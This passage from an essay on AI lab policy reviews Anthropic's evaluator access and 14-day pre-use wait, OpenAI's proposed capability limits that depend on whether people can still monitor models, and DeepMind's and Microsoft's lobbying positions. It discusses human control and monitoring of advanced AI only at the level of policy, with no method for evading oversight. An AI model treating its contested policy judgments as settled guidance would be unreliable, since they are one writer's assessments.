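Anthropic could answer much of this through its embedded evaluators, who could examine the original schedule and how the company used its computers, and publish their conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks labs have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Training dates and total computing use reveal much less than a model's design does, so a lab could start by sharing those. For future delays, it could give its evaluators the schedule in advance.

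The 14-day wait has the same weakness, and is at most a quarter of the period Amodei wants the law to impose. During the wait, Anthropic won't use a new model that advances the frontier for research that makes later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security research once it considers it safe for internal use. A shorter wait is defensible while rivals have none, because nobody is obliged to do everything a fair scheme would require before that scheme exists. But two weeks gives researchers little time to find a subtle fault, so Anthropic should publish what it learns from the trial.

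### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human capabilities improved, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first limit would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and they invited other labs to make the same commitment.

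They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The score depends on the test text and how the developer divides it into pieces, so two labs can compare their results only if they test in the same way.

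Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists several objections to OpenAI's proposal. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, and it gives governments no specific role. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who introduced the idea on 22 November, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures from internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

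This call is much vaguer in content than Amodei's. Altman described it as a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal, which is fair, but OpenAI had published a full blueprint for federal law six months earlier. The promise never to surrender human control also commits OpenAI to almost nothing, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a system surrendered control. Brockman's signature would be more convincing if he explained how the proposal fits with his donations to Leading the Future.

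OpenAI's conduct was better evidence of its sincerity than its essay, because it can't recover the weeks it lost when it paused in September. It has also decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common yardstick. OpenAI has proposed a measure and a reason for the first limit, and Anthropic has proposed evaluators and a waiting period. Together these are most of the parts of an offer that rivals could accept, but neither company has yet combined them into a dated promise to stop at a stated level if named competitors do the same. The Banks–Schiff bill would make such a promise safer to accept, so both companies have a practical reason to endorse it.

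### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind joined the three-lab talks, and Hassabis backed Amodei's September essay. Google's endorsement of the Banks–Schiff bill is useful because the bill would let labs coordinate without risking a lawsuit. But the bill would only permit Google to slow down, and Google opposed the mandatory evaluations that Massachusetts legislators proposed. It could show that it wants more than permission by proposing a specific alternative or making a conditional offer like Anthropic's.

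Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) was fairly specific, proposing licences for developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Two years later, Microsoft reportedly lobbied for the moratorium on state AI laws. It could reply that it had always wanted federal licences, but the moratorium didn't include any. The company could settle the matter by publishing what its lobbyists asked senators for.
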